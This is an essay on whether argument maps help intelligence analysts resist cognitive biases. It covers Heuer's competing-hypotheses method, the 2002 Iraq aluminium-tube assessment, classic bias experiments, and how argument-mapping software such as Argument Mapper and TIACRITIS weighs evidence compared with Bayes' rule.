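# Argument mapping as a debiasing aid for analysts: does laying out the arguments for and against reduce confirmation bias, anchoring and framing effects?

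## Argument maps and the biases they are meant to reduce

An argument map is a diagram of the reasons for and against one claim. The claim, or contention, is at the top. Boxes beneath it hold supporting reasons and objections, and lines connect each box to the claim it bears on. Any reason or objection can have supporting and opposing boxes of its own. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin developed forerunners of the method in the twentieth century, and university teachers now use software versions to teach critical thinking. Intelligence services have taken up argument maps for debiasing, the psychologists' term for measures meant to reduce errors of judgment. Advocates hold that an analyst who draws a map will be less prone to certain well-documented errors, such as clinging to a first opinion or passing over the evidence against it. Many experiments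 have some bearing on whether maps reduce these errors, but few test this directly.

The errors matter because analysts have to explain a present situation, reconstruct what led to it and predict what comes next, as Spellman (2011) describes the job in *Individual Reasoning*. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, argued that analysts are most useful where the available facts leave major gaps, which is also where adversaries try hardest to hide or fake the facts (essay reprinted in Bruce, 2016, *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*). Analysts must then persuade colleagues and managers who have views of their own before the judgment goes to officials who may act on it. They also can't count on learning from the outcome, because they may never find out what the right answer was, whereas a firefighter sees how the fire responds to the water (Arkes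 and Kajdasz, 2011, *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*).

Interpreting troop movements near a border is a common example of the problem. In early October 1973 CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria had mobilised forces, but they thought the activity was for training or for defence against a feared Israeli attack. Their assessment for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on 6 October was that war was unlikely. Kissinger had learned from other sources hours earlier that it had begun.

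### A small argument map

Suppose, then, that an analyst in some invented country has to judge why a neighbour's troops have moved up to the frontier. She thinks they are there for an exercise. Her map might look like this, with each level of indentation bearing on the line above it:

- Contention: The troops at the border are there for an exercise.
  - Reason: The army holds an exercise in this region every autumn.
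  - Reason: The units have left most of their ammunition in depots.
  - Objection: The army has set up field hospitals near the border.
    - Reply: The army sets up field hospitals in every large exercise.

The conventions are simple, though students find them hard to follow. According to Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, each box should hold a single complete sentence that could be true or false. Words like "because" and "therefore" stay out of the boxes, since the lines already show these connections. Software usually colours reasons green and objections red.

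Most reasons also depend on an unstated assumption, which map-makers call a co-premise. The field hospitals are evidence against an exercise only if an army in training does not need them. If the analyst writes this assumption in its own box beside the objection, the map shows that the reply attacks the assumption. The reply questions whether the hospitals are relevant, even if satellite photographs leave no doubt that they exist. If the reply is false, the objection regains its force, but the two reasons above are unaffected, and the analyst must still decide how much weight to give them.

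A map of this kind has one contention. Johansson (2024) insists on this in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis* because some manuals for analysts mix several hypotheses into one diagram, which loses the clarity the diagram is meant to provide. An analyst who wants to see the case for an attack should draw a second map.

### How intelligence services came to teach such techniques

The method most closely associated with reducing bias in intelligence work is a different one, developed by Richards Heuer, a CIA operations officer who became a methodologist in the agency's analytic directorate in 1975. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote a series of internal articles explaining to analysts what cognitive psychologists had found about making judgments from incomplete and ambiguous information. The CIA published them as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which argues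 that analysts typically pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop there. This check proves little, because much of the evidence would fit other answers equally well.

His remedy, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, was an eight-step procedure known as ACH. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses, ideally with colleagues of differing views, and then the evidence and arguments for and against each, including assumptions and expected evidence that is missing. She puts the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She then drops items that do not help distinguish the hypotheses, and tries to disprove each hypothesis rather than prove it. Finally, she checks the few items that drive the result, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, and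 lists future events that would show the judgment to be going wrong.

For the troops at the border the matrix could begin as follows.

| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Show of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army holds an exercise here every autumn | + | + | + |
| Most of the ammunition is still in depots | + | − | + |
| The army has set up field hospitals | − | + | − |

The first row has no diagnostic value, since an attacker could use the exercise season as cover. Heuer's rule is that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and here each has one. If the analyst accepts the reply in her map, that this army sets up field hospitals in every large exercise, both minuses in the last row become pluses, because a show of force would probably take the form of such an exercise. Attack is then the least likely hypothesis, and the other two tie. The result also depends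 on the ammunition report, and the sixth step is to ask what would follow if that report were wrong or a deception. Heuer treated the count only as a rough ranking and left the decision to the analyst.

For some years this was one approach among several, and even Davis admitted that he had needed about twenty years to appreciate the benefits of structured analysis. Attitudes changed after October 2002, when a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report became the usual evidence that confirmation bias had contributed to the failure. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) cites it for that purpose, but adds in a footnote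 that such anecdotal evidence may itself be an instance of confirmation bias. In December 2004 Congress required the intelligence agencies to practise alternative analysis. The agencies now teach structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for laying out reasoning step by step. These include ACH, devil's advocacy, exercises in which some analysts play the adversary, and argument mapping, which Johansson reports the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency use in training. Heuer and Randolph Pherson recommended an argument map as the natural next step after ACH, to test the hypothesis that the matrix had favoured.

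### The biases, and how experiments detect them

Davis thought that warnings alone do no good. He reported one observer's comparison of cognitive biases to optical illusions, which people go on seeing even after they have read the label. This is why people are interested in procedures for reducing bias. The description of Uncharted's *Argument Mapper*, a mapping tool for analysts, names five biases that the tool is supposed to counter: confirmation bias, anchoring, the framing effect, neglect of probability and conservatism. Researchers study each of these with a different kind of experiment.

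*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. Other researchers count biased weighting of evidence as another form. *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition* (Gertner, Zaromb and colleagues, 2016), which describes a test that the US intelligence community's research agency commissioned, treats seeking, interpreting and weighting evidence separately, as do the experiments.

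Biased search was the first of these biases to be studied in the laboratory. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sequences, and he told them whether each one fitted. People who suspected "numbers that go up by two" would try 1-3-5 and learn that it fitted. The true rule was any three ascending numbers, so 1-3-5 could not expose their mistake, but 1-2-3 would have. Researchers measure the bias by the share of tests that could have proved the person wrong. This is an imperfect measure of bad reasoning, because looking for support sometimes turns up evidence against a theory. In Spellman's example, an analyst who suspects a country of developing every type of weapon of mass destruction looks for confirmation and finds biological research but no nuclear work, which undermines the broad theory.

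Experimenters detect biased interpretation by giving the same evidence to people with opposite beliefs. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper did this with invented studies that gave mixed results on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each took the results as support for their own view.

A subtler bias is to recognise that an item counts against one's view but give it too little weight. In a 1989 experiment that Cheikes and colleagues describe, Martin Tolcott, Freeman Marvin and Paul Lehner asked pairs of US Army tactical intelligence analysts to estimate which of three routes an enemy would take and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The pairs then received three rounds of fifteen reports. In each round, three reports supported each of the two most likely routes and nine were neutral, so the evidence as a whole gave no reason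 for greater confidence, but confidence tended to rise anyway. When the analysts rated the 45 reports from −2 to +2, they usually recognised the contrary ones as contrary but gave them less weight than the supporting ones, and sometimes attributed them to enemy deception. The scale lets an experimenter separate the two forms of bias. Rating a contrary report as supporting is misinterpretation, while rating it −1 when neutral judges rate it −2 is underweighting.

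Anchoring has two senses, and writers on intelligence do not always say which they mean. In the numerical sense, a figure seen beforehand pulls an estimate towards itself, even if the figure is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, and the gap between the two measures the bias.

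Anchoring can also mean keeping a first hypothesis when later evidence should change it. Experimenters measure this by releasing evidence in stages. Cheikes and colleagues selected sixty items of evidence about a real explosion on the battleship USS Iowa so that two explanations looked strongest early on but a third looked best by the end. A participant free of anchoring should have moved towards the third. However, the test depends on the experimenters' ratings of the evidence, and they concede that participants who disagreed with those ratings may have had good reason to keep their earlier view.

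The framing effect is a change in people's choices depending on whether the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 example, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 would die and one with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. Only 22 percent of that group took the certain option, although the options were the same as the first group's. Experimenters measure the effect as the difference in choices between groups that read the two wordings.

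Neglect of probability means judging a possibility by how striking it is and ignoring how likely it is. Researchers usually test for it by varying the probability and checking whether people's responses hardly change. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001 that people would pay about $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only about $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, people would pay $1 and $18.

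Finally, conservatism is revising a belief in the right direction but too little. Measuring it requires a correct answer for comparison, which Ward Edwards obtained in the 1960s with poker chips. One bag holds 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, another holds the reverse, and the experimenter picks one at random. The experimenter then draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight reds and four blues. Each red multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue divides them by 7/3, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a 97 percent probability that the bag is the mostly red one, but people typically estimate between 70 and 80 percent.

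Outside the laboratory nobody has such a figure, and conservatism is hard to tell from anchoring on a first hypothesis or from underweighting. Any of the three biases could explain what a supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts recalled ten years after the 1973 war. He said his team had decided not to panic until they saw X, then not to sound the alarm until Y, then to wait for Z, and by then the war had started.

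Success against one bias is weak evidence of success against others, or even against another form of the same bias. Gertner and colleagues tested more than 2,000 US adults in each of two field studies and found that scores on different confirmation-bias tasks barely correlated, and the same was true of the anchoring tasks. A map might therefore improve how analysts weigh reports without making their searches for evidence less one-sided.

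### What the comparison group must share

If analysts who map the border problem show less bias than analysts who do not, the map may not be the cause. The mappers may have had more time, say forty minutes instead of twenty. They may have had more information, if their evidence came already sorted into pros and cons. The effort of writing something down could also explain the difference. To attribute the difference to the map, an experimenter needs a control group that works on the same evidence for as long and about as hard, for example by writing ordinary notes.

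A 1980 study by Asher Koriat and colleagues, which Arkes and Kajdasz describe, used a simple design to test whether writing down reasons reduces overconfidence. One group answered two-option questions and stated its confidence. A second group also wrote a reason for the answer it chose, and a third wrote a reason for the answer it rejected. The second group was as overconfident as the first, but the third was better calibrated. Since the second and third groups did the same sort of writing, the improvement must have come from the contrary reason rather than from the writing.

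Few studies of analytic techniques are this well controlled. In Cheikes and colleagues' experiment on ACH, both groups read the same sixty items, but only the ACH group first took a tutorial, which stressed the importance of disconfirming evidence. If that group had done better throughout, the advice, rather than the matrix, might have been the reason. Testing people twice is also a problem, because they can learn from the first test what to watch for. Gertner and colleagues therefore added groups that skipped the first test.

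An agency deciding whether to pay for a mapping course can learn from a loose comparison whether trained analysts do better than untrained ones. But it would also need to know whether an hour with a plain list of pros and cons would help as much, because then it could save the cost of the software.

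## Why a map might reduce bias, and why it might not

Most of the case for maps as a protection against bias is theoretical. Advocates infer from features of the diagram how it should change an analyst's thinking. A realistic example makes this inference easier to judge, and Lengbeyer works through one in detail in *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community* (2014).

### The aluminium tubes

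In 2002 many US analysts concluded that Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme, because it was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes abroad. They reasoned that the tubes' metal, an alloy called 7075-T6, and their very precise manufacture made them suitable for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but not for conventional rockets. Lengbeyer, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, suspects that this argument, which takes three sentences in prose, seems convincing because readers make the same assumptions as the analysts without noticing.

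He began by deleting remarks that had no bearing on the conclusion, such as a complaint about Iraq's defiance of the international community. He then put the contention at the top with the attempted purchase beneath it, and asked what else would have to be true for the purchase to support the contention. He repeated the question for each claim that he added. Slightly simplified, his map looks like this, with "assumed" marking what the analysts had left unsaid:

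- Contention: Iraq has reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme.
  - Stated: Iraq is trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes.
  - Assumed: Iraq will use the tubes for nuclear weapons.
    - Assumed: Iraq will use the tubes in centrifuges.
      - Stated: The tubes are suitable for centrifuges.
      - Stated: The tubes are unsuitable for conventional rockets.
        - Stated: The tubes are of 7075-T6 aluminium, which is unsuitable for conventional rockets.
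          - Objection: Many countries, including Iraq, have used this aluminium in rockets.
        - Stated: The tubes meet tighter tolerances than conventional rockets need.
        - Assumed: Iraq would not want tighter tolerances than it needed.
          - Objection: Iraq copied its rocket from an Italian model.
      - Assumed: Iraq has no other use for the tubes.
      - Assumed: Iraq will put the tubes to the use that suits them.
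    - Stated: Centrifuges can make highly enriched uranium.
    - Assumed: Highly enriched uranium can go into nuclear weapons.

Statements at the same level generally together support the line above, but the metal and the tolerances are independent reasons for thinking the tubes unsuitable for rockets.

The map shows that the argument jumps from what Iraq could do to what it would do. The analysts had said only that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges, which gives little reason to expect that Iraq would use them that way. The argument makes the same jump lower down the list, where it assumes that Iraq would enrich uranium with the centrifuges and put the uranium into weapons. Lengbeyer notes that a complete map would have to develop those steps too.

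Both objections come from the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the failure. Their consequences are easy to trace on the map. If the claim about the metal fails, the claim about tolerances still supports the view that the tubes could not be for rockets. If both fail, nothing supports that view, so there is little reason left to think the tubes were for centrifuges, and the purchase is no longer good evidence of a weapons programme. The analysts had other evidence that Lengbeyer did not map, so he does not conclude that their contention was unreasonable.

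This is a demonstration by an advocate who knew the outcome, and he took the decisive objections from an inquiry held after the war. A map drawn in 2002 would have had a place for them, but somebody would still have had to enter them. Somebody could have done so, because the Energy Department's specialists already thought that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 recorded their disagreement. The other agencies had access to the objection and gave it little weight. A map would have shown them which part of the argument it challenged, but they would still have had to decide how far to believe it.

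### Five mechanisms and what each predicts

Advocates propose five mechanisms by which maps could reduce bias. These would produce different experimental results, so experiments could in principle distinguish them.

A map might reduce bias by relieving working memory, which can hold only a handful of separate ideas at once. Even the simplified map above has fifteen statements. An analyst who works in her head will lose track of some, and may well lose the ones that fit her opinion least. Hunt Lab's *Argument Mapping and Logical writing*, which describes a course for analysts at the University of Melbourne, gives a more general version of this explanation, that mapping helps overcome cognitive limits that get in the way of analysing reasoning. Mapping should reduce the underweighting of contrary evidence and anchoring on a first hypothesis, because an early report stays as visible as a late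 one. Cullen and Sharma have tested the working-memory explanation, which implies that a map should help little with four items of evidence and a great deal with forty, and should most help people with the poorest working memory. A plain list on paper relieves memory too, so any advantage of a map over a list would have to come from the layout.

A map may reduce one-sided search because its layout shows where objections are missing. Lengbeyer treats a large expanse of green, the colour of supporting reasons, as a sign that nobody has questioned the premises enough. Uncharted's tool also lets analysts add a box for a gap in the evidence. To test this effect, an experimenter could let people request further reports before they judge, much as Wason let people propose number sequences, and count the requests that might prove the favoured answer wrong. If the layout helps, mappers should make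 more of these requests than people who take notes.

The effect should also depend on the notation. *Graphionale* (2026), a study of how diagrams of a language model's reasoning affect people's decisions, used a model instructed to convert text into argument maps whose arrows show support and never opposition. Such a map doesn't look incomplete when it has no objections. If people searched just as evenly after drawing support-only maps as after drawing maps that can show objections, a visible gap where objections belong could not explain the benefit. A stronger prompt to list objections is not always better, because people who struggle to think of many may take the difficulty as a sign that they were right.

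The tubes example best illustrates the third mechanism, putting unstated assumptions into words. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009 tells analysts to write out every premise that their judgment needs, but Lengbeyer complains that it gives no practical advice on finding them. Mapping supplies a method by having analysts ask at every line what else must be true. Analysts interpret new reports in light of what they already assume, so an unwritten assumption can keep them from seeing that a report contradicts their first hypothesis. If mapping brings such assumptions into view, it should reduce biased interpretation and anchoring on a first hypothesis. To test this, an experimenter could have some people map a case and others write notes on it, then give both groups a report that contradicts one of the hidden assumptions without mentioning the conclusion. The mappers should see the connection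 more often than the note-takers and lower their confidence further.

Spelling out assumptions might also reduce neglect of probability. An analyst who moves from "suitable for centrifuges" to "will use them in centrifuges" treats something possible as likely, which is easier to do when the possibility is as alarming as an Iraqi bomb. Johansson reports Heuer and Pherson's claim that mapping also discourages analysts from ignoring base rates (how often events of a given kind occur) because it encourages them to record all the relevant facts. If so, changing the base rate in an experiment should shift mappers' estimates more than other people's. This prediction is shakier than the others, because no rule of mapping requires a box for the base rate and analysts can still leave it out.

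A map can also help colleagues criticise an argument. Someone who distrusts a prose assessment must first work out where it goes wrong, whereas a reader of the tubes map can point to the line about tolerances and dispute only that. Johansson counts this among the main benefits, since a map shows a group where its members disagree. Gustafson similarly argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured techniques in general give commanders a clear understanding of how analysts reached an assessment. The protection against confirmation bias comes from the colleagues, who are less attached to the conclusion than its author is. An experimenter could test this by planting errors in an argument and giving it to some reviewers as a map and to others as prose. If maps help, the reviewers with the map should find more errors in the same time, and the author should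 revise more after hearing from them. An analyst working alone would not gain this benefit, so experiments on individuals cannot detect it. A team whose members all share the same mistaken assumption would gain little.

The last mechanism is delay. Heuer thought analysts settle on an answer too early. If drawing a map makes them wait, it should reduce anchoring on a first hypothesis, and people who map before judging should do better than people who judge first and map afterwards. But if delay alone explains the benefit, people who spend the same time summarising the evidence without drawing a map should do as well as the early mappers.

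The usual procedure may not delay the verdict at all. Heuer and Pherson tell analysts to start by writing the lead hypothesis at the top. Uncharted's tool recalculates the support for a hypothesis as the analyst rates each item, so she sees a provisional verdict throughout. The tool also lets her start from the evidence and work upwards, and an experiment on delaying the verdict would have to use that order.

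### What analysts learn to draw

Tim van Gelder, the philosopher who developed the mapping program Rationale and directs the Hunt Lab, has been a leading advocate of mapping for analysts. He starts from the view that intelligence failures often happen after the information has been collected. In *Another intelligence failure shows we need more rigour*, van Gelder (2021) gives the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as an example, because the necessary information was abundant and well-resourced organisations were already gathering it. Better reasoning might prevent failures of that kind, but more collection would not.

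The Hunt Lab's course, which Ashley Barnett teaches, applies this to written reports. Its premise is that many arguments are wordy or confusingly arranged because the writer is unsure how the reasoning fits together. Analysts learn to diagram an argument, look for what it leaves out, and order and signpost the reasons so a reader can follow them. They can use the same map to draft a report, review it, or keep track of a debate.

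This is a good case for maps as an aid to clear writing, but showing that they improve accuracy takes a further step. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a study of the standards the Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses to judge the quality of US analysis, finds that one assumption behind those standards is that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Advocates of mapping make the same assumption. It is plausible, but a clear report can still be wrong if the analyst never considered the true explanation.

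Johansson's more basic complaint is that writers on intelligence describe argument maps loosely and disagree on what goes into them. Heuer and Pherson put a single hypothesis or tentative judgment at the top. Uncharted's designers describe a tree of hypotheses and sub-hypotheses in which the analyst can compare several alternatives at once. Robert Clark, in a widely used textbook, has analysts formulate hypotheses to answer a main question, and credits ACH with helping them question assumptions and notice missing evidence. Johansson thinks the map provides these benefits, and finds it unclear what Clark thinks the map is for.

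Like Heuer and Pherson, she would draw the map only after using ACH or a probability calculation to choose a hypothesis. She would also separate facts, value judgments and tentative judgments such as "somebody probably stole the missing item", because each needs a different check. She argues that putting a probability on every box would produce misleading results.

The disagreement matters because a finding about one kind of diagram may not hold for another. It also affects how a map could reduce bias. If analysts follow Johansson's order, they have already used ACH to favour a hypothesis before they draw the map, so the map cannot delay that judgement. Any protection against a premature choice would have to come from ACH, which has had mixed results in experiments.

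One instruction that Johansson quotes might even make bias worse. Heuer and Pherson tell analysts to make sure that every objection has a rebuttal, and they treat an objection without one as a sign of a flaw in the argument. Johansson criticises their colour scheme for this as convoluted and says it might provide false security. The rule itself is also a problem, because an analyst who likes her hypothesis can nearly always find some rebuttal. Some of the Army analysts in Tolcott's experiment attributed contrary reports to enemy deception, and under this rule their maps would have looked complete.

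### Objections to the theory

A map can fail to correct a one-sided search because the analyst chooses what goes in the boxes. If she has looked only for signs of an exercise, her map will be just as one-sided, however neat it looks. Mappers can also differ when they work from the same text. Lengbeyer gives two sets of assumptions that would complete the tubes argument about equally well. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022), which describes mapping an academic dispute from published papers, warns that different analysts may well reconstruct the same text differently. That mapping process did not include judging the strength of the arguments. Software that weighs hypotheses still needs somebody to identify all the alternatives from the evidence beforehand, as Toniolo (2022) points out.

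A map makes omissions easier for other people to see. A reviewer can scan it for claims with no objection beneath them, which is much harder in five pages of prose. Designers can also give the analyst less choice about what to consider. Lowrance's *Template-Based Structured Argumentation* (2008) describes templates, which are ready-made hierarchies of questions that the analyst must answer with references to source material. A template for troop movements could include a question about medical units that the analyst might not have thought to ask. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) proposes ways to calculate how much an item of evidence would change the conclusions of an analysis. Agencies could use such calculations to collect the reports that matter most instead of those that an analyst hopes to find.

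Templates and calculations of the value of evidence are improvements, but a template is limited by its designer's understanding of the problem, and nobody can calculate the value of evidence that nobody has thought of. Neither helps an analyst who works alone and starts with a blank map.

A tidy map may also raise confidence without raising accuracy. Heuer and Pherson recommend mapping the hypothesis favoured by ACH partly because doing so increases confidence in both analyses. But if the map uses the same evidence as the ACH matrix, agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Gheorghe Tecuci and colleagues, whom Johansson cites, warned that attaching numbers to hypotheses may give analysts a false sense of confidence if there are no arguments to show why the evidence is relevant.

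Lengbeyer expects the opposite. He thinks that people who see how many doubtful assumptions their view needs will become humbler about it and perhaps act less boldly, which he does not see as wholly good. He cites a 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, in which people became less sure of political policies they supported, and more moderate, after having to explain step by step how the policies would work. The experiment does not fit mapping well. Participants who instead listed their reasons for supporting a policy did not become more moderate, and a map without objections is closer to a list of reasons. His argument is therefore stronger for maps that include serious objections than for maps in general. Experimenters should record confidence and accuracy together, since greater confidence does no harm if accuracy rises to match.

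The theory gives almost no reason to expect a map to reduce anchoring on an irrelevant number. The 65 on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune was no reason for any estimate. Nobody would put it on a map, so neither the analyst nor her colleagues could challenge it there. Advocates can reply that figures in intelligence work usually have some claim to relevance. Suppose an analyst estimating the number of troops at the frontier has read that last year's exercise involved 40,000. On a map, that figure supports her estimate only if she assumes that this year's exercise is about as large, and a colleague can dispute the assumption. Mapping the reasons for a higher and a lower number might also remind her of facts she had overlooked because of the first figure. So the theory predicts some help with numbers that seem relevant and none with arbitrary ones. A finding that mapping did not help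 with the wheel of fortune would not refute the rest of the theory.

Framing raises a different problem, because the contention itself can be framed. If the contention is "We should choose the programme that saves 200 people", an analyst will probably write reasons about lives saved and may never mention that 400 others would die. The choice of hypothesis can matter in a similar way, although this is not strictly a framing effect. A report that counts as a reason when the contention is that the troops are there to attack may count as an objection when the contention is that they are there for an exercise.

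The remedy is to draw a second map with the rival hypothesis or the other wording at the top. If this works, people who read about lives saved and people who read about deaths should make more similar choices when both groups map both wordings. However, a second map takes extra time, and an analyst who thinks of rewording the contention has already noticed the frame. A fixed rule, such as requiring any contention that gives the number saved to also give the number lost, could help those who have not noticed, but it would work equally well in an ordinary memo.

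Lengbeyer has a similar doubt about mapping as a whole. He observes that drug companies make new drugs look good by testing them against placebos instead of the best existing treatment, and he thinks enthusiasts for mapping should be wary of doing the same. He would compare mapping with standard form, a numbered list of stated and assumed premises with the inferences the writer draws from them. The wording would be practically the same as in a map.

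Lengbeyer cites an unpublished 2014 thesis by E. Horn at Monash University, which found that philosophy students understood arguments better as maps than in standard form or in prose. Those students were reading other people's arguments. To test people who lay out their own, Lengbeyer suggests teaching everybody both methods, then randomly assigning them one to use on the same problem and comparing the results. He would bet on maps and finds it hard to blame anyone who starts using them before the results are in, though he asks whether he is relying on faulty hidden assumptions.

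## Software that weighs the evidence: how it calculates and how it was tested

An analyst who draws a map by hand still has to decide how far all the boxes together support the contention. Some programs calculate this overall support from the analyst's ratings of each item of evidence. In principle, this could help someone who notices contrary reports but gives them too little weight, because the program applies the same arithmetic to both sides.

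Uncharted's Argument Mapper weighs the evidence in an argument map. Its designers, William Wright, David Sheffield and Stephanie Santosa, published the main rules in 2017, so readers can check by hand what the tool would do with a small map.

### How Argument Mapper reaches a verdict

The analyst breaks her hypothesis into smaller ones, attaches evidence to them and rates each item for credibility (how strongly she believes it) and relevance (how much it would bear on the hypothesis if it were true). Each rating can be none, very low, low, medium, high or very high. The program takes the lower of the two as the item's inferential force, so a well-documented fact that hardly bears on the hypothesis counts for little, as does a highly relevant report from a source she doesn't trust.

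When several items bear on one hypothesis, the analyst picks a "gate" to combine them. She uses "Any" if one item would be enough, and the program passes the strongest force up to the hypothesis. She uses "All" if the hypothesis needs every item, and the program passes up the weakest force. She uses "On balance" for evidence on both sides, and the program finds the result in a lookup table. For example, very high support against very low opposition gives a result of high.

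The map of the troops at the border needs all three gates. Suppose the analyst enters these ratings:

| Box | Credibility | Relevance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army holds an exercise here every autumn | very high | medium | medium |
| Most of the ammunition is still in depots | very high | very high | very high |
| The army has set up field hospitals | very high | very high | very high |
| Assumption: an army in training does not need field hospitals | very low | very high | very low |

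Either of the two reasons could support the contention on its own, so she joins them with "Any", which gives very high support. The objection needs both the hospitals and the assumption, so she joins those with "All". She rates the assumption very low because she has accepted the reply that this army sets up hospitals in every large exercise, and that makes the whole objection very low too. Combining the reasons and the objection with "On balance" gives high support for an exercise.

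The autumn exercises did not affect this result because the ammunition report was stronger. But if she learned that the ammunition report came from an unreliable informant and cut its credibility to low, the autumn exercises would become the strongest reason, and support would fall to medium before the objection was counted.

The analyst still chooses the ratings. The Army analysts in Tolcott's experiment who dismissed contrary reports as enemy deception would have given them very low credibility here, and the program would have carried that bias up to the top of the map. The choice of gate can also decide the outcome. If one item has very high force and another has low force, their combined force is very high under "Any" and low under "All". Analysts can override the calculated result, but the program then colours the hypothesis yellow, so a reviewer can ask why.

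### What the grades lose

Four reports that agree usually make a stronger case than one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence, accounts for this by multiplying odds. Suppose that four reports are independent and that each is three times as likely to reach the analyst if the neighbour is planning an attack as if it is not. Each report then triples the odds that an attack is planned. If the odds were even at first, one report makes them 3 to 1 and four make them 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1.

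In Argument Mapper, four medium reports together rate as medium, the same as one report, whether an "Any" or an "All" gate joins them. The tool also has no place to enter the odds of an attack before the reports came in. If troops have often gathered at this frontier but hardly ever attacked, those odds might be 1 to 100, and the same four reports would then leave an attack slightly less likely than not.

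| Odds of an attack beforehand | Probability after one report | Probability after four reports | Argument Mapper, one or four medium reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 75% | 99% | medium |
| 1 to 100 | 3% | 45% | medium |

This is awkward for a tool meant to counter conservatism, the bias that Edwards measured with poker chips. If an analyst entered his draw of eight red chips and four blue ones as twelve items of evidence, they would all have the same force. The program would weigh the strongest red chip against the strongest blue one, and the result would be the same if the draw had been four reds and eight blues. She could enter the whole draw as a single item, but then she would be estimating its force herself, which is the judgment that people get wrong.

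The "All" gate tends to err the other way, by making a chain of uncertain steps look more reliable than it is. Argument Mapper took much of its method from programs that Gheorghe Tecuci and others built at George Mason University, and one of these, TIACRITIS, uses the same rule. *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS*, by Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, gives the example of a foreign informant code-named Wallflower. A case officer records what Wallflower tells him, a translator puts it into English, and a reports officer edits the translation and sends it to the analyst. The program rates the result by its weakest link. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Wallflower is right and a 90 percent chance that each of the four later steps went well. By the weakest-link rule, the analyst can be 90 percent sure of what she reads. But if the five can fail independently,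 the chance that none did is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent.

The probability that every link in a chain holds can't be higher than the probability of the weakest link, and the two are equal only if the weakest link never holds when another fails. Argument Mapper's designers could answer that their grades are not probabilities, so they shouldn't be expected to multiply. That defence is harder to make for the George Mason programs, which attach percentages to the words. Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of "likely", which means a probability between 55 and 75 percent. They also let analysts combine sub-hypotheses by an average or a weighted sum. An average doesn't solve the problem of the four reports, since the average of four equal grades is the same grade.

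### Why the designers avoided Bayes' rule

The calculation is based on Baconian probability, a way of ranking degrees of support that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed in the 1970s, drawing heavily on how courts treat evidence. Uncharted's designers prefer it to Bayes' rule because analysts often cannot list every possibility, and because many of their questions concern one-off events, for which there are no statistics.

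The point about unrepeatable events is weak, because Bayes' rule works just as well on a person's degrees of belief as on frequencies. The George Mason group accepts this. In *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents*, Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2019) list subjective Bayesian probability among the approaches that do not depend on counting cases.

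A better reason is the work involved. The analyst would have to judge how likely each report was under every hypothesis and how far it depended on the other reports. In their paper on TIACRITIS, Tecuci and colleagues object to the very large number of probability judgments this can require. They also point out that courts have always stated standards of proof in words, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", and that centuries of attempts to put numbers on them have failed.

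Treating dependent reports as independent can make an analyst far too confident. If all four reports about an attack go back to the same informant, they should triple the odds only once, which raises even odds to 75 percent. An analyst who treated them as independent would arrive at 99 percent. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* uses a method that assumes items of evidence are independent, but acknowledges that this may not be true of real analyses. The "Any" gate avoids the mistake because it never adds reports together. Analysts have to deal with both kinds of evidence, though, and the gate is about right for four reports that share a source but far too cautious for four that don't.

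The 2019 paper also argues that the strength of the evidence is separate from its completeness, which I find the most persuasive part of the case for Baconian methods. The other approaches measure how strongly the available evidence favours a hypothesis, while a Baconian also asks how many relevant questions are still unanswered. An analyst might have excellent evidence on two of the five things that would have to be true for an attack and none on the other three, and her readers ought to know that. This is a reason to report completeness alongside a probability, but not a reason to score four independent reports the same as one.

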